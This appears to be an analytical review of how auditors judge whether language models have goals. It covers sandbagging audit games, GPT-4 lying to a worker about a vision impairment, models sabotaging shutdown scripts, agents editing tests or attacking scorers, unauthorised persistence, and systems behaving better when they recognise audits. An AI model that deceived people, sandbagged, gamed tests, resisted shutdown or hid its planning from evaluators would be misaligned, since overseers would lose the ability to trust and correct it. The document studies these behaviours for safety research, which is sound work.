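In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models for auditors to classify. Two deliberately performed below their ability (sandbagged) in certain conditions, and three were benign. The red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones.

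In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. A single correct demonstration always restored a sandbagging model's performance, but it sometimes improved a benign model too. The auditors ultimately classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate error rates. The benign models were also designed to look suspicious, so the three false alarms out of three can't be used to estimate how often auditors would wrongly flag an ordinary model.

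*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested its automated auditors on clean runs and on runs in which agents were known to have gamed an evaluation. Auditors from three model families reliably detected the gaming and agreed that a further 40 runs showed none. This is encouraging for obvious cases, though only five runs contained known gaming. Gaming is also easier to establish than goal-directedness, because an agent that alters a test to obtain a pass has gamed it whether it acted from habit or to raise its score.

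### Anecdotes and ambiguous instructions

Much of the public evidence about the goals of language models comes from striking individual cases. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses one from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether the model was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

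The paper describes this as a basic form of planning, in which a goal supplied by a person leads to a sub-goal that nobody wrote down. The inference is reasonable, but one conversation doesn't show how often the model lies or whether it lies more in some situations than in others. The researchers could have let the model choose between workers who refused to help robots and workers who didn't mind. If it had lied equally often to both, it probably would not have been lying to get the puzzle solved.

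In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn against relying on anecdotes. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. Arghal and colleagues draw on this warning when they write that the evidence for scheming is limited and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or knowledge of the mechanism. An anecdote can show that a system is able to deceive somebody, which may be enough reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence about why the system did it.

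Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on working, which prompted claims of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in this setting. They concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering.

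Palisade later tested more models and wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some models still sabotaged the shutdown script when the prompt explicitly told them not to, in some conditions up to 97% of the time. Ambiguous instructions therefore can't explain every case. But these results don't establish self-preservation either, since a model that gives too much weight to its task would also interfere with shutdown.

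The two sides disagree mainly about which goal the models had. A model that disables the shutdown script so that it can finish its problems is acting for an outcome, so the DeepMind explanation replaces self-preservation with another goal, task completion. An auditor could accept that these models were goal-directed in the experiment without deciding whether self-preservation was their goal. To separate the two goals, she could arrange for another system to finish the problems after the shutdown. A model whose only goal is to complete the task would then have no reason to interfere.

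Motives are harder to judge when many agents act together. Suppose most agents in a large group attack an outside company's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. An investigator reads the agents' written reasoning and concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

That conclusion identifies an immediate aim. An agent might want to understand the scorer to raise its score, to check that it had understood its task, or for some other purpose. Written reasoning is useful evidence because the agent produces it while working, but it may leave out what determined the action. Researchers could test the conclusion by fully explaining the scorer at the start and checking whether agents still try to attack. They would also have to explain why some agents did not join, since a motive that fits the group may not fit every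 member.

### What a clean result is worth

A system that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. Good behaviour in an audit is therefore weaker evidence that a system lacks misaligned goals than bad behaviour is that it has them.

Clean audit runs are weaker evidence that an agent lacks a goal if the agent can recognise audits. Suppose a coding agent that pursues passing scores edits its tests in 60% of the runs it takes to be real but in only 5% of the runs it recognises as audits, while an agent without this goal edits them in 2% of all runs. Ten clean runs reduce the odds that the agent has the goal by a factor of about 7,800 if it never recognises the audit, but by only about a quarter if it always does. A single edit raises the odds 30-fold in the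 first case and still raises them 2.5-fold in the second.

An audit may also find nothing because the auditor never created the conditions that trigger the behavior. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaves normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made two versions of the model write users' messages instead of replies, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator discovered the behavior in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with the other.

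Recognising a test can also produce a misleading positive result. A model that notices an obviously staged opportunity to misbehave may treat the scenario as fiction and continue the story. The auditor should therefore check whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent as the scenario is made more realistic. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses judges to rate both the realism of each scenario and the target model's awareness of being evaluated, though a judge who reads only the conversation will miss any awareness that the model doesn't mention. The paper also found that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

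The scenarios in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) are useful because each gives the model a task and a separate opportunity to weaken a control over itself, which the task does not require. Taking that opportunity is therefore harder to explain as mere overeagerness to finish the task. An automated auditor ran the tests repeatedly in 16 scenarios, and another model graded the results. All the positive results for unauthorised persistence came from a single scenario. An auditor would want to reword that scenario before concluding that the model has a general goal of staying active.

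Different behaviour in tests doesn't by itself prove that a system has a goal. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, the red team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a particular cue, such as a password. The researchers treat this as a stand-in for strategic sandbagging, in which a system would underperform to achieve something else. But a fixed rule that links one kind of input to weak answers could produce the same results.

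### Grading intentionality

Regulators and companies may have to decide how closely to supervise a system before anyone has established what its goals are. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a grade for this purpose, the Functional Intentionality Test (FIT), and an evaluation procedure called FIT-Eval. They use "intentionality" to mean a pattern of behaviour and make no claim about consciousness.

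Evaluators would give the system planning problems, tasks with several tools, and interruptions. They would then score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions: purpose (a stable objective), foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), temporal commitment (persistence), and coherence between means and ends. The average of the five scores would determine the system's level.

| Average score | Intentionality level |
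|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 |
| 1 to below 2 | 1 |
| 2 to below 3 | 2 |
| 3 to below 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 or above | 4 |

Chiappetta and Mahari recommend stronger oversight at higher levels, and say that systems shouldn't reach the top levels by default. Their only worked example is a hypothetical contract-drafting system that scores about 3.0. They suggest that a lawyer approve its key clauses.

The grade applies to the product, so it can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the coding agent scores 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3 on the five dimensions in the order given above, an average of 3.0, which puts it at level 3. If engineers remove the loop that keeps restarting it, its temporal commitment might fall from 4 to 1. The average would then drop to 2.4, which would put the agent at level 2. This suits Chiappetta and Mahari, who want developers to limit memory, planning and tool use where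 the risk justifies it.

The average is less convincing as evidence that a system has a goal. A system with no purpose but full marks on the other four dimensions would average 3.2 and reach level 3. The five scores would probably rise and fall together in practice, but the formula doesn't require them to. A system that scores 3 on every dimension would also drop to level 2 if one rater lowered one score by a point.

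Raters also need candidate goals to score purpose and coherence. A rater will find the coding agent's edits incoherent if they think its goal is to repair the function, but highly coherent if they think its goal is to pass the tests.

Chiappetta and Mahari call FIT a proposal, not a validated benchmark. They acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably people would score it, and that a system might display intentional structure in an evaluation but not in use. The opposite error could be more serious for oversight. A system that recognised that it was being evaluated could hold back its long-term planning, receive a low grade, and therefore be supervised less.
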